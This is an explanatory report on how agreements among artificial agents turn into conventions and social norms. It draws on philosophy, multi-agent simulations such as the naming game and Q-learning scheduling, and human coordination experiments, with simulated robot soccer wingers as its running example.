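# How Agreements Among Artificial Agents Become Social Norms, and What Breaking Them Costs

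## What distinguishes an agreement, a convention and a norm?

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its situation and chooses its own actions. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in the same environment and affect one another, such as trading programs in an online market or language models that divide a software project among themselves. The best action for one agent often depends on what another does, so the agents need a way to settle who does what. Their designers can decide part of this in advance, but the agents have to work out the rest. The arrangements they reach differ a good deal in how firmly the agents keep to them.

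Researchers have used RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition with a league for simulated players, as a test bed since the 1990s. A team of eleven programs might start a match with player 7 covering the left wing and player 8 the right. If the two players have promised each other to do this, they have an agreement. If neither has promised anything but each expects the other to take the usual side, they have a convention. If the whole team treats a player who leaves its wing as being at fault, the team has a norm. A spectator might see no difference between these cases, at least until a player left its wing.

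### Agreements and commitments

An agreement is an arrangement that identifiable agents have accepted and can renegotiate among themselves. A commitment is what one agent owes another under an agreement. Software agents usually take on commitments by sending messages of an agreed type. *Regulated MAS*, a 2013 survey by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues on how to govern systems of independent agents, gives the example of an auction, where an agent that bids for a product commits to pay the amount of the bid. Player 7 takes on a commitment in much the same way when it accepts the left wing.

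In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis distinguishes two ways that accepting an agreement can change the situation. First, talking gives each party evidence of what the other intends. If both want their actions to fit together, that evidence is enough, even if each openly keeps the right to change its plans. Second, a promise adds an incentive, because whoever breaks it bears the blame. If the promise is strong enough, keeping it becomes the best choice whatever the others do, and Lewis remarks that this gets rid of the coordination problem without solving it. With robots, the designer decides which of the two applies. For example, a robot player can announce its position to its teammates but lose nothing by abandoning it. They then know where to expect it, but can do little to keep it there.

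### Conventions

Lewis's main interest was in how people coordinate without agreeing. Suppose the two wingers never discussed their positions. Each earns 1 if they take different wings and 0 if they crowd onto the same one (player 7's payoff comes first):

| | Player 8 goes left | Player 8 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 7 goes left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 7 goes right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

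Two of the four outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither player could do better by changing its choice alone. The payoffs favour neither equilibrium over the other, so each player needs some reason to expect a particular choice from its partner. An agreement provides one, but precedent can too. If player 7 happened to go left last time and it worked, both players have some reason to expect the same again, and each repetition strengthens that expectation.

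Lewis builds his first definition on this. A regularity in a population's behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem that general conformity solves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out a fuller version, which adds that all this is common knowledge, that if all but one member conform, everyone wants the last to conform too, and that some other regularity could have served instead. Philosophers have attacked nearly every clause, yet *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably the received view. This report uses a simpler working definition, in which a convention is a regularity that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it.

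An agreement can start a convention that outlasts it. Lewis describes four campers who keep covering the same ground when they search for firewood. They agree once and for all that Morgan will look to the north, Jones to the east, Owen to the south and Griffith to the west. At first, perhaps, each man keeps to his direction because he promised. Years later, they have forgotten the agreement. Thomas, who replaces Morgan, never made the promise or heard of it, but he goes north to have the ground to himself. A replacement program for player 7 that had studied the team's old matches would take the left wing for the same reason.

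### Norms

A norm is a standard that a group expects its members to meet, whether or not they agreed to it. If a member breaks it, the others may blame or punish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly uses the word for a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, with social sanctions and pressure typically keeping those rules in place.

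In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough members of a population know and prefer to follow on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, which she calls an empirical expectation, and that enough others expect them to follow it, which she calls a normative expectation. For some members, the normative expectation counts only if those others may back it with sanctions. A convention requires only the empirical expectation.

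The extra condition matters when the agents' interests conflict. Suppose each winger earns credit for its own goals, and running back to defend uses energy. With the numbers from Bicchieri's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both earn 3 if both run back and 1 if neither does. If only one runs back, it gets 0 and its partner gets 4. Staying forward earns more in either case (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so a purely self-interested winger won't run back, whatever it believes its partner will do.

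A norm follower ranks the four outcomes differently. From best to worst, they are both players running back, neither running back, only its partner running back, and only the norm follower running back. Two such players face a coordination game instead of a dilemma, and each does better by running back as long as it expects the other to do so. The norm is fragile because it depends on this expectation. Bicchieri points to laboratory games in which cooperation starts high and falls steeply once some players defect.

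Computer scientists who build norms into multi-agent systems have not agreed on what "norm" means. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) give three definitions of a normative multi-agent system. One comes from the social sciences and concerns patterns of behaviour with a social function. Another requires that agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and that the system specifies how far agents may modify them. The third treats norms as a mechanism for organising the system, with ways to create, communicate and enforce them.

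Most of this work assumes that an agent can break a norm. Noriega and colleagues call it regimentation when a system makes violations impossible, and regulation when agents could commit them but choose not to. In soccer, only the goalkeeper may handle the ball. If a simulator ignored other players' attempts to catch it, the rule would work like a law of physics. If the simulator lets the catch happen and awards a penalty, the rule is a norm.

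### Four points of comparison

| | Agreement | Convention | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | The agents that accepted it | Nobody, strictly; it guides any agent that expects the others to follow it | Every member of the group, newcomers included |
| **Who may change it** | The parties, by renegotiating | No agent alone; enough of them must come to expect something else | An authority, where one issued it; otherwise the group, as its expectations shift |
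| **How fast it can change** | As fast as the parties can talk | Slowly by drift, quickly if everyone gets the same signal | Usually slowest |
| **Who reacts to a breach** | The party that held the commitment | Often nobody; the breaker bears the loss | Any member, or an appointed enforcer |

The last row is the most useful for telling the three apart in practice. If player 7 leaves the left wing and so breaks an agreement with player 8, only player 8 has grounds to complain, because the goalkeeper was not part of the agreement. If staying on the wing is a norm, the goalkeeper may also object, as may a substitute who joined the team yesterday.

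The entry on speed for norms describes only a tendency. Lybäck (1999), in *Transient Diversity in Multi-Agent Systems*, writes that agents can renegotiate even long-lasting agreements much more quickly than norms. This is plausible for norms that rest on what members believe about one another. Bicchieri describes norms that most people privately dlslike but still obey, because each person takes the others' obedience as a sign of approval. But in a computer system, an authority may have issued the norm. Noriega and colleagues treat changing a norm as repealing it and then enacting a new one, and software could do both in a moment.

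The distinction between conventions and norms is also blurry. Lewis held that conventions tend to become norms because, once a convention prevails, each member of the group knows that the others expect and want it to conform, and they will tend to reproach or distrust a member who does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Gilbert replies that this tendency is not essential to conventions, since rational agents could follow one without ever regarding it as a norm or trying to enforce it. A group of people who behaved this way would be odd, but we should expect it of simple programs, because a program can reproach others only if its code or training gives it a way to.

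### Lybäck's conjecture

In his master's thesis (Royal Institute of Technology, Sweden; on arXiv since 2003), David Lybäck examines what makes the members of an artificial team more alike or more different. He counts both norms and agreements among the forces that make them more alike, but says that teams typically expect looser compliance with agreements than with norms. The long-term agreements he describes concern strategy, role structure and overall goals. They include what sports teams call locker-room agreements, which players make while they can talk freely and use when they cannot.

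Lybäck writes that long-term agreements can turn into norms through a process of norm formation, which he leaves outside the scope of the thesis. In a footnote, he suggests that whether a team needs to make a norm out of an agreement may have to do with "the cost of breaking the agreement". He thinks it better to leave some agreements loose, because making them norms "might exaggerate conformity, and thus reduce team performance".

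Lybäck's conjecture consists of two sentences in a footnote, both containing "might". He neither derives it nor tests it. The thesis contains one small soccer experiment, and he warns that it gives his theories no empirical support. The conjecture still deserves attention because, as Bicchieri observes, many norms do society no good and are hard to remove once established. Lybäck's footnote concerns an earlier stage, when the arrangement is still an agreement and the team can decide whether to let it become a norm.

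### Whose cost?

"The cost of breaking the agreement" can mean what an agent loses by breaking it (the breach cost) or what the other agents lose as a result (the breach harm). Lybäck does not say which he means, and the two readings lead to nearly opposite conclusions.

Bicchieri expects conventions to become full social norms when a breach harms others. A reckless driver, for example, causes accidents in which other people get hurt, and they blame the driver. Traders on a stock exchange floor, who signal with their fingers how many shares they want to buy or sell, need no such norm because they already have every reason to use the standard signals. A trader who makes up private signals fails to communicate and loses the chance of a deal, but nobody else is worse off and nobody condemns it.

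If Lybäck meant breach harm, his suggestion fits Bicchieri's. If he meant breach cost, it is hard to see why a high cost should create a need for a norm, since an agent that would lose a lot by breaking an agreement will usually keep it unprompted. The case for a norm is strongest when breach harm is high and breach cost is low. For example, a winger that earns credit only for its own goals is in this position when it leaves its wing to try to score.

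How the designer rewards the players therefore matters a great deal. If the team's score is the only reward and all eleven share it, a goal conceded down the empty left wing reduces player 7's reward exactly as much as everyone else's. Player 7 will then leave its wing only by mistake or because it has seen something better to do. A norm could still guard against the mistakes, but it would also discourage player 7 from leaving when it has good reason to.

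Noriega and colleagues distinguish sanctions that compensate the victim of a violation from those that punish the violator to discourage a repeat. The size of the compensation depends on the breach harm, while a punishment adds to the breach cost. Once a norm is in force, the breach cost therefore includes any sanctions its enforcers impose. A test of whether costly breaches lead to norms has to measure the cost before the norm exists.

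### Three claims to test

The footnote runs together three claims that could be true or false independently of one another.

**Teams do better with a norm when breaches are harmful.** This does not mean that a norm will arise. A fair test of the claim would hold the breach cost steady, vary the breach harm, and compare teams that enforce their positions with teams that have merely agreed on them. Bicchieri's discussion of the stag hunt gives some reason to expect the test to support the claim. Two hunters who cooperate get 2 each and a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1, but one left waiting alone for the stag gets nothing. In a small party, where a single desertion may lose the stag, the hunters might want to punish deserters. This is an argument about incentives, without measurements.

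**Norms increase conformity.** Conformity means acting as others act, even when one's own information favours another action. In soccer, how close together players stand is a poor measure of conformity, because players who all hold their assigned positions are following the same rule in different places. Lewis illustrates the general point with a telephone call that gets cut off. If both parties follow the rule that the original caller rings back, one dials and the other waits. A norm about positions could make players much more obedient while leaving them as spread out as before. A test has to count how often players keep to the rule when what they can see favours breaking it, first when the rule is an agreement and then when it is a norm.

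Lybäck's word "exaggerate" suggests that conformity lowers performance only beyond some level, where more of it does more harm than good. Some conformity is necessary, since a team whose players ignored their positions altogether could hardly coordinate, and Lybäck himself credits norms with upholding the conformity that cooperation needs. Elsewhere in the thesis, he illustrates the harm with a goalkeeper that has an original and very successful way of positioning itself. A team that mistakes typical behavior for correct behavior classes this keeper as abnormal and may drop it. The keeper is imaginary, so the example shows only how conformity could lower performance. To find out whether it does, an experimenter would have to vary conformity directly, including by means other than norms, and count the goals.

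Lybäck's advice to keep some agreements loose depends on both claims about conformity being true of the same team at the same level of conformity. It does not depend on the claim about costly breaches, which is relevant to deciding which agreements a team should turn into norms despite the risk.

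## By what steps does an agreement become a norm?

Researchers who simulate norms usually describe the change from agreement to norm as part of a life cycle, in which somebody creates a norm, other agents recognise it, it spreads, they enforce it and internalise it (keep to it without outside pressure), and it eventually decays. Lybäck did not examine how this change happens.

### The life cycle of a norm

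*Modeling Norm Dynamics in Multiagent Systems* (Frantz and Pigozzi, 2018) compares four models of this life cycle and then proposes its own. The earliest, by Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), concerns norms among states. The other three draw on research into multi-agent systems, and the most detailed of them, by Hollander and Wu (2011), distinguishes ten processes. The same word sometimes has different meanings in different models. Finnemore and Sikkink use "emergence" for the creation of a norm, while Hollander and Wu use it for the repeated cycle through which a norm takes hold in a population.

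Hollander and Wu begin with a potential norm that someone has deliberately created. A designer may have written it into the agents, or the agents may have created it themselves, for instance by negotiating. The agreement between players 7 and 8 is at this stage, and the other nine players need not know about it.

The goalkeeper can learn of the agreement only by being told or by watching. It sees player 7 on the left in match after match, which might be due to a rule, a habit or chance. Reprimands would help it decide which, but they can be hard to interpret. Savarimuthu and colleagues (2010) simulated a restaurant in which agents had to work out whether customers should tip. A customer who leaves no tip is reprimanded for something it did not do, so their program searched the events leading up to sanctions for the missing action. Frantz and Pigozzi note that this approach needs visible signals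 of reward or disapproval. If the team always kept its agreement, the goalkeeper would have no such signals to learn from.

Once a few players have recognised the rule, it can spread through instruction or copying. In many simulations, a norm counts as having emerged when a set share of the agents follow it. Frantz and Pigozzi put the minimum at a third, which would be four players out of eleven. This threshold is based only on what agents do, not why they do it, so four players who reached it might have only a convention. Most of the simulations in Frantz and Pigozzi's survey test for emergence by checking whether agents converge on the same choice, so they are often better evidence about conventions than about norms.

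Enforcement is closer to what separates the two. Hollander and Wu distinguish sanctions from an observer, sanctions that an agent imposes on itself (such as guilt), and cases where deviating is against the agent's own interests anyway. The last case is an ordinary convention, and the wingers have that motive from the start, but the goalkeeper's reprimand is new. According to Frantz and Pigozzi, an enforcer must represent the norm internally in some way but need not believe in it. A goalkeeper that thought the rule pointless could still enforce it because the captain expected it to.

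In Hollander and Wu's model, enforcement is a step between hearing of a norm and internalising it, whereas Frantz and Pigozzi treat it as what keeps the whole cycle going. When the goalkeeper reprimands player 7, any teammate who hears it can learn the rule, accept it and later reprimand someone else.

Hollander and Wu divide internalisation into accepting the norm, possibly altering it, and making it part of the agent's own motives. An agent may reject a norm that conflicts with what it already believes or wants. It may also get the norm slightly wrong, so that "stay on the left wing" becomes "stay in the left half". Frantz and Pigozzi add that such changes can happen at any stage, for example when a bystander mishears a reprimand. Most simulated agents skip these steps and adopt a norm as soon as they encounter it. Unlike these, each agent in Verhagen's 2001 model compares its own likelihood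 of taking an action with its group's, and gradually shifts its own towards the group's.

Norms can also end. If opponents stopped attacking down the wings, the goalkeeper would have less reason to complain about an empty wing. Hollander and Wu treat forgetting as a separate process that makes room for new norms, while Frantz and Pigozzi regard it as a by-product: a norm that agents stop reinforcing gradually loses its relevance. A rule in a program's memory does not fade by itself, so a software player may go on obeying it long after its teammates have stopped reinforcing it, unless the designer has made the rule's weight depend on recent reinforcement.

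Frantz and Pigozzi argue that a norm can begin without anyone creating it on purpose, when an agent identifies a rule in what others already do. This matters for agreements because it gives them a second way to become norms. Suppose players 7 and 8 agree on which wing each will play for a single match, then keep to the arrangement out of convenience. A new teammate may take the pattern for a team rule and start correcting others who depart from it. The team would then be developing a norm that neither winger had proposed and whose merits nobody had considered.

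### The newcomer

If player 7 drifts into the middle, player 8 can remind it of what it agreed to. If a substitute has replaced player 7, that reminder no longer works, and player 8 has to appeal to something more general, such as "our left winger stays on the left". The rule now applies to whoever fills the position, and at about this point the agreement becomes a norm.

The substitute is in a worse position than player 7 was. Player 7 accepted the left wing in return for player 8 taking the right, and could ask to reopen the bargain. The substitute had no say in the terms, and player 8 alone can't release it from them, because the other players now have expectations too. The substitute also has to find out that the rule exists. Someone who replaces a party to a mere convention also has to discover it, but isn't bound by terms set by others and doesn't need to be released from them. If Thomas,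 the new camper in Lewis's example, looked for firewood in the wrong direction, he would not have broken any rule of the camp.

Philosophers disagree about what has to happen in the group for the rule to count as a norm. On Bicchieri's account, it depends on what the members believe and prefer, so the change may be gradual. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026) argue in *What are social norms?* that attitudes are not enough, and that a group makes a norm by communicating mutual support for it, often without words, much as people make laws by voting and contracts by signing. On this view, eleven players who all privately thought that wingers should hold their positions would have no norm until they showed one another their support, for example by visibly backing a goalkeeper who shouted at a straying winger.

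The second account is more practical for people who build agents, because they can log the messages that players exchange more easily than they can establish what a player expects. But it leaves a puzzle about the substitute, who was not there when the team expressed its support and has to work out from later behaviour that a norm exists.

### The tacit route: recognising a norm before adopting it

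On the tacit route, nobody proposes a rule. Players repeat an arrangement, come to expect it of one another, and eventually treat the expectation as a demand. The last step is the hardest to explain, and a simple imitator never takes it. In a 2001 model by Epstein, for example, each driver looks at the drivers within a set distance and takes whichever side of the road most of them use. This is enough to produce uniform driving, but no driver has a notion that it *should* keep to that side.

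Conte, Andrighetto and colleagues gave their agents such a notion. Their design, EMIL-A, extends a common type of agent program that keeps separate records of what it believes, wants and intends to do. In Frantz and Pigozzi's account, the agent collects information that might indicate a norm, including what others do. This information passes from short-term towards long-term memory, and the agent treats a rule as a candidate norm only if further evidence reinforces it. A successful candidate becomes a normative belief, which the agent stores on a "normative board" together with plans for acting on it. These beliefs then influence which goals and actions the agent chooses.

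A substitute built this way might see left wingers stay wide in several matches and hear the goalkeeper tell one of them off for coming inside. It would first conclude that the team has a rule and only then decide what to do about it. Because it can recognise a norm without adopting it, the substitute can also break the norm knowingly, warn a teammate about it or ask for a change, whereas an imitator can only copy the majority or fail to copy it.

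Campennì and colleagues used the approach in a 2009 simulation with four settings, each with some actions of its own and one action common to all four. In some runs the agents could move between settings. In others, after a certain point, they had to stay where they were and interact only with the agents around them. New norms could arise in the separated groups and compete with one another. The researchers doubted that imitation could explain how different norms coexist in one population.

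The simulation shows that agents designed to think in terms of norms can acquire norms that nobody wrote down for them. It can't show that repetition would produce norms in agents without that ability. People already think in terms of norms, so they are better subjects for finding out what repetition adds.

### Does repetition give a convention normative force?

Guala and Mittone (2010), in *How history and convention create norms*, tested this with a coordination game, which Guala later described in detail in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*. Students in Exeter and Trento played in anonymous groups of three, without talking. In each round, every player chose red or blue. If all three chose the same colour, each earned 10 tokens, worth three euro cents apiece; otherwise, nobody earned anything. Groups found a common colour fairly easily, and the great majority then stuck to it.

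In the tenth and last round, the experimenters tempted one player in each group to switch colours. They told only that player that the payoffs had changed. Choosing the usual colour would now earn all three players 200 tokens (€6), while switching would earn the tempted player 300 (€9) and the other two nothing. The partners would learn afterwards what this player had done, but the group would never play again.

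Only 29% of the tempted players switched. To find out how much of this restraint came from ordinary decency, the experimenters had other students play a single round. Two players chose in turn. The third saw that the first two had picked the same colour, then faced the same choice between 200 tokens for everyone and 300 for themselves. Here, 68% switched. Guala attributes the difference to the nine rounds that the first groups had played together.

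In both versions, a player who switched gained €3 and cost the other two €6 each, so the breach cost was negative and the breach harm was €12. Since neither differed between the versions, something about the shared history must have made the players more likely to keep to the convention. The experiment is good evidence that a convention can hold after it has stopped being in a player's interest, but it did not test whether harmful breaches make norms more likely.

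Guala considers two other explanations for why players conformed, that they acted from mindless habit or that they were repaying their partners for cooperating. Against habit, he points to a later study in which players faced four tempting rounds instead of one. They conformed about as much in the fourth as in the first, though they had had time to notice what they were giving up. In a further version, a computer made the partners' final moves according to the group's convention, so the tempted player had no deliberate choice to repay. This did not change how much players conformed.

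In the computer version, however, the partners had still played the earlier rounds themselves, so a tempted player might have felt loyal to them without thinking that anyone ought to keep choosing red. The single-round game removed both the convention and the shared history, so it can't separate their effects. A better comparison would be a group that cooperated on an unrelated task for nine rounds before facing the temptation for the first time. Guala leaves open whether the pressure came from a joint commitment of the kind Margaret Gilbert describes or from something else.

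The experiment also recorded only what players would give up to conform, not whether their partners would have blamed them for switching. Przepiorka et al. (2022), in *How norms emerge from conventions (and change)*, studied such judgements in another laboratory game by asking participants what they thought people should do, what they believed others thought, and how far they approved of the others' behaviour. Conventions gained normative force even within a short experiment, and this made them harder to change, especially if they produced equal outcomes and the incentives shifted only a little. On this evidence, a deal in which two wingers take turns at the tiring job would become harder to change than one that always gives it to the same player. The colour game fits this pattern, since conforming paid everyone the same.

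### Does a greater risk make norms stronger?

The experiment in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to Lybäck's suggestion about the cost of breaking an agreement. The experimenters recruited 286 people in Spain for a 30-day online study, with one round of the same game on each of 28 days. For each round, they formed new groups of six and gave each member 100 points. If a group spent at least 300 points in total, its members kept what they had not spent. If it spent less, they faced a set probability of losing all their remaining points for that day. The probability was 0.9 in half of the rounds and 0.6 in the other half, and one session began with the higher risk while the other began with the lower.

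An equal share was 50 points. Suppose five members pay it and the sixth pays nothing, so that the group falls short. The table gives the average consequences:

| | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sixth member's average payoff after paying 50** | 50 | 50 |
| **Sixth member's average payoff after paying nothing** | 40 | 10 |
| **Breach cost (to the sixth member)** | 10 | 40 |
| **Breach harm (to the other five together)** | 150 | 225 |

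Raising the risk therefore raised both the breach cost and the breach harm. We can't tell from the experiment which of the two caused any change in norms, so we can't use it to choose between the two readings of Lybäck's footnote.

Using Bicchieri's definition of a norm, the researchers asked participants each day what they expected others to pay, what they thought people should pay, and what they believed others thought people should pay. They calculated the norm's strength by multiplying scores for how closely a group's expectations agreed, how accurate they were, and how narrow a range of behaviour they allowed. The average strength was 0.72 at low risk and 0.80 at high risk, compared with 0.42 for random answers. Average payments were only slightly higher at high risk, at 52 points rather than 48, but because the threshold lay at exactly six equal shares, groups reached it much more often,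 75% of the time rather than 48%.

These strength scores could rise even if nobody felt any obligation. At a risk of 0.9, paying 50 is the obvious choice if the others do the same, and people who all see this will agree with one another and predict one another well. Two other measurements are better evidence of a norm. On the last day, participants could punish others, and they punished people who had paid less than 50 far more than those who had paid exactly 50 (6.2 against 2.3 points). They also punished low payers somewhat more after high-risk rounds than after low-risk ones (6.7 against 5.8), but this difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.071).

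On eight of the days, the researchers also asked participants what they would pay, depending on what most of the group paid and thought was right. Participants offered 34 points on average if most paid less than 50 and thought less than 50 was right, 44 if most paid at least 50 but didn't think everyone should, and 49 if most paid less than 50 but thought everyone should pay at least 50. The group's opinion alone made more difference than its behaviour alone, though the opinion could not affect anyone's points. But about 37% of participants ignored both, and another 26% paid less when others paid more.

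When the risk rose in one session, payments went up to the high-risk level at once. When it fell in the other, payments started above the first session's low-risk level and then declined by about a third of a point per day. This pattern is consistent with a norm that formed under threat and outlasted the threat for a while. Similarly, a team might adopt strict positions against a dangerous opponent and keep them after that opponent has gone. But each order of risks had only one session, and the sessions took place three months apart, so this comparison is weaker than the one between high and low risk within the same people.

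The human experiments suggest that an arrangement becomes a norm more readily if the same people repeat it, if it treats them equally, and if the group has much to lose when it fails. They do not show that this is true of agreements, because the participants in the colour game and the risk game could not talk and so had no agreement to start from. People who have explicitly agreed to a temporary arrangement might resist making it a rule, or they might feel bound by it sooner.

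### What carries over to artificial agents?

The incentives carry over most easily. Any agent that correctly calculates its expected points will find that the expected loss from falling short is larger at a risk of 0.9 than at 0.6. It could therefore contribute its share more reliably at high risk without having any norm.

How an agent responds to history and opinion depends on how it makes decisions. A program that maximises its own tokens and has correct information about the payoffs in the tenth round of the colour game will switch every time, whether it has played nine rounds with its partners or none. A program that has learned by trial and error to press red may keep pressing it because it has not yet tried anything else under the new payoffs. An observer who applied the same test to this program as to the students would mistake slow learning for a norm. To rule this out, an experimenter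 would have to check that the program has information about the gain from switching and can act on it.

The same goes for what others think one should do. Many participants in Szekely and colleagues' study paid more when they learned that others believed they should, though they gained nothing by it. An artificial agent responds to such beliefs only if its reward, code or training gives them some weight. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of blame and obligation, so they may respond more than a simple game-playing program would, but the percentages from human subjects can't be used to estimate how strongly.

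A designer who wants a particular agreement to become a norm would therefore do better to give the agents a procedure for making norms openly than to rely on repetition.

### The explicit route: proposing and approving a norm

*A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) describes such a procedure. The paper observes that most existing systems for creating norms while agents are running used a central mechanism, with no input from the agents the norms would govern. In its design, ordinary participants can request a new norm or a change to an old one, and agents called synthesizers draft it. Each synthesizer is responsible for some of the participants and sees only part of the system.

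Participants might make a request because obeying the current norms leads to a conflict, because breaking one is repeatedly the rational choice, or because they have thought of something better. Suppose player 7 finds that its agreement with player 8 works well, but that substitutes keep wandering off the wing. It sends its synthesizer a request that gives the circumstances and the reason, and may include a proposed rule if it can write one.

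The synthesizer may reject the request straight away. Otherwise it drafts a norm, or checks the one player 7 suggested, and considers whether the norm would solve the problem. It then posts the draft on a discussion board, where the other synthesizers can challenge it and ask for revisions. If they approve the draft by consensus or vote, it goes to the "Oracle", a decision-maker with access to the state of the whole system. The Oracle considers whether the change would conflict with norms from a higher authority or make the system unstable. In some applications, a human would also have to approve it.

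If the Oracle agrees, the norm enters the official set and the synthesizers announce it to their participants. Each participant still decides for itself whether to adopt it. Morris-Martin and colleagues say the norm has emerged only when a large enough share of the agents comply. They suggest reconsidering the norm's place in the system if a large share of the agents break it.

This procedure removes some of the difficulties of the tacit route. The norm is written down and dated, and a substitute can learn it from its synthesizer without interpreting the goalkeeper's shouting. The team can also consider whether an agreement should become a norm. On the tacit route, a team may discover that an agreement has become a norm only when somebody gets into trouble for departing from it. Here the synthesizers could reject player 7's request on the grounds that the wingers need to be free to move.

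But the synthesizers may not be well placed to judge this. Morris-Martin and colleagues appeal to the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principle that people affected by rules should help make them, yet participants in their system neither vote on a draft nor see the discussion. The researchers kept ordinary participants off the board so that simpler agents could still join the system. As a result, player 8 could be bound by a rule about its own agreement with player 7 without being consulted. A designer could fix this by requiring the original parties' consent, although an agent that later replaced one of them would still have had no say.

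The proposal is a position paper without an experiment, so we don't yet know how often such a procedure would turn useful agreements into norms, or turn loose ones into rules the team would be better off without. Because approval and adoption are separate steps, a researcher could measure this by recording when the Oracle approved a rule about the wings, when most of the players began to follow it, and whether any player ever objected to a breach.

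## How does a local agreement spread through a whole population of agents?

In the procedure that Morris-Martin and colleagues propose, a rule that began between two wingers reaches the rest of the team through a central announcement. Many populations have no central authority to announce rules. Each agent reaches agreements with the few others it deals with and carries the results into its next encounter. An agreement can spread widely this way, even though no agent sees more than its own encounters. Researchers often call the outcome a norm, but in most of their experiments nobody objects when an agent deviates from it, so it is only a convention.

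### The naming game

The simplest model of the process is the naming game, in which a population has to find a shared name for something. Any name will do if everybody uses it. Each agent keeps a list of the names it currently considers possible, and all the lists start empty. The game then repeats these steps:

1. Draw two agents at random, one as the speaker and the other as the hearer.
2. The speaker picks a name at random from its list and says it. If its list is empty, it first invents a name and adds it.
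3. If the hearer's list lacks that name, the encounter fails and the hearer adds the name.
4. If the hearer's list contains the name, the encounter succeeds and both agents delete every other name.

Suppose players 7, 8, 9 and 10 need a word for the space behind the opposing defence. The table shows each player's list after every encounter in one possible game.

| Encounter | Player 7 | Player 8 | Player 9 | Player 10 |
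|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Player 7 invents "gap" and says it to 8** | gap | gap | (empty) | (empty) |
| **2. Player 9 invents "lane" and says it to 10** | gap | gap | lane | lane |
| **3. Player 8 says "gap" to 9** | gap | gap | lane, gap | lane |
| **4. Player 10 says "lane" to 7** | gap, lane | gap | lane, gap | lane |
| **5. Player 9 says "gap" to 7** | gap | gap | gap | lane |
| **6. Player 7 says "gap" to 10** | gap | gap | gap | lane, gap |
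| **7. Player 8 says "gap" to 10** | gap | gap | gap | gap |

After two encounters the team has two local agreements, one in each pair. Which one spreads depends on the fifth encounter, when player 9 knows both words and happens to say "gap". If it had said "lane", players 7, 9 and 10 would all have kept only "lane", and player 8 would have been the only one who hadn't. Neither word is better, but the more common one tends to extend its lead, because agents say it more often and their hearers more often recognise it. Once every list holds the same single word, no agent has anything else to say and the convention is permanent.

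The essay *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) reviews twenty years of research with this model. It takes its title from a 2006 paper in which Baronchelli and colleagues found that the switch from many competing words to one became more abrupt as the population grew. In 2015, Baronchelli and Damon Centola ran a version with people, who met in pairs and earned a reward if they gave the same name to a picture of a face. When anyone could meet anyone, the whole group settled on one name.

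The simulated agents in the basic model have no goals, no information about the population they belong to, and none of the expectations that Lewis's definition of a convention requires. The model is useful because it shows that agents can converge without any of these, but its agents have no way to object to a player who keeps saying "lane".

### Agreements between agents in different roles

In the naming game, everyone ends up doing the same thing, but under the wingers' agreement one player goes left and the other goes right. Vouros (2015), in *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies*, simulated agents with a problem like the wingers'. Each agent had one or two of four roles (worker, boss, family member and dependent) and had to schedule meetings with its neighbours in a network.

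Every role had two periods of the day, preferred one of them, and had its own private names for both. A worker and a boss therefore had to work out how their names matched and agree on a period. Some roles were also incompatible. For example, an agent who dealt with both a boss and a family member could not see them in the same period.

In each round, an agent chooses a period for each kind of meeting and a guess about how the names match. It sends both to the neighbours concerned, who send back their own decisions, and it counts how many agree. It then calculates a reward:

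reward = *a* × utility + *b* × feedback + payoff from the meetings held

The utility is the role's preference for the chosen period, plus 3 for every scheduling constraint the choice satisfies and minus 5 for every one it violates. The feedback is 3 for every neighbour that agrees and minus 5 for every one that disagrees. Vouros made *b*, the weight on feedback, ten times as large as *a*, the weight on utility. If *a* is 1, turning one neighbour's disagreement into agreement adds 80 to the reward, while repairing one violated constraint adds only 8. The agents therefore learn above all to match their neighbours.

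They learn by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate, *Q*, of how much reward each choice brings in each situation. After each round it corrects the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *c*) ← *Q*(*s*, *c*) + α [reward + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *c*′) − *Q*(*s*, *c*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current guess about how the names match, *c* is the period it chose, and *s*′ and *c*′ are the next situation and the choices available in it. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and δ sets how much future rewards count. If the estimate is 50, the reward is 120, α is 0.1 and the agent ignores future rewards (δ = 0), the new estimate is 57. When a choice keeps leading to agreement, its estimate rises until the agent nearly always makes that choice.

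Vouros compared agents that kept such estimates independently with pairs of neighbours that kept a joint estimate for each pair of choices and updated it with both agents' rewards. In both versions, each agent considers only its own neighbourhood. Agreements spread because neighbourhoods overlap. A worker with three bosses does best with a period that suits all three, and each boss has other workers to satisfy, so the pressure to match passes along the network.

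The table gives the average number of rounds until 90% or all of the agents had agreed, in networks where a few agents have many neighbours and most have few. Vouros stopped after 1,000 rounds.

| Agents | Average number of neighbours | Independent: 90% | Independent: all | Collaborative: 90% | Collaborative: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 287 | 288 | 230 | 278 |
| 50 | 4 | 576 | 948 | 467 | 680 |
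| 100 | 4 | 660 | over 1,000 | 534 | 901 |
| 200 | 4 | 738 | over 1,000 | 769 | over 1,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 372 | 725 | 718 | 959 |

Larger societies took longer to agree, and the last few agents were often the slowest to do so. With 100 agents and four neighbours each, the collaborative learners needed 534 rounds to reach 90% agreement and another 367 to reach full agreement. Earlier studies usually stopped counting at 90% or below, so they left out this final stage. Extra neighbours helped the independent learners considerably but gave the collaborative learners no overall benefit.

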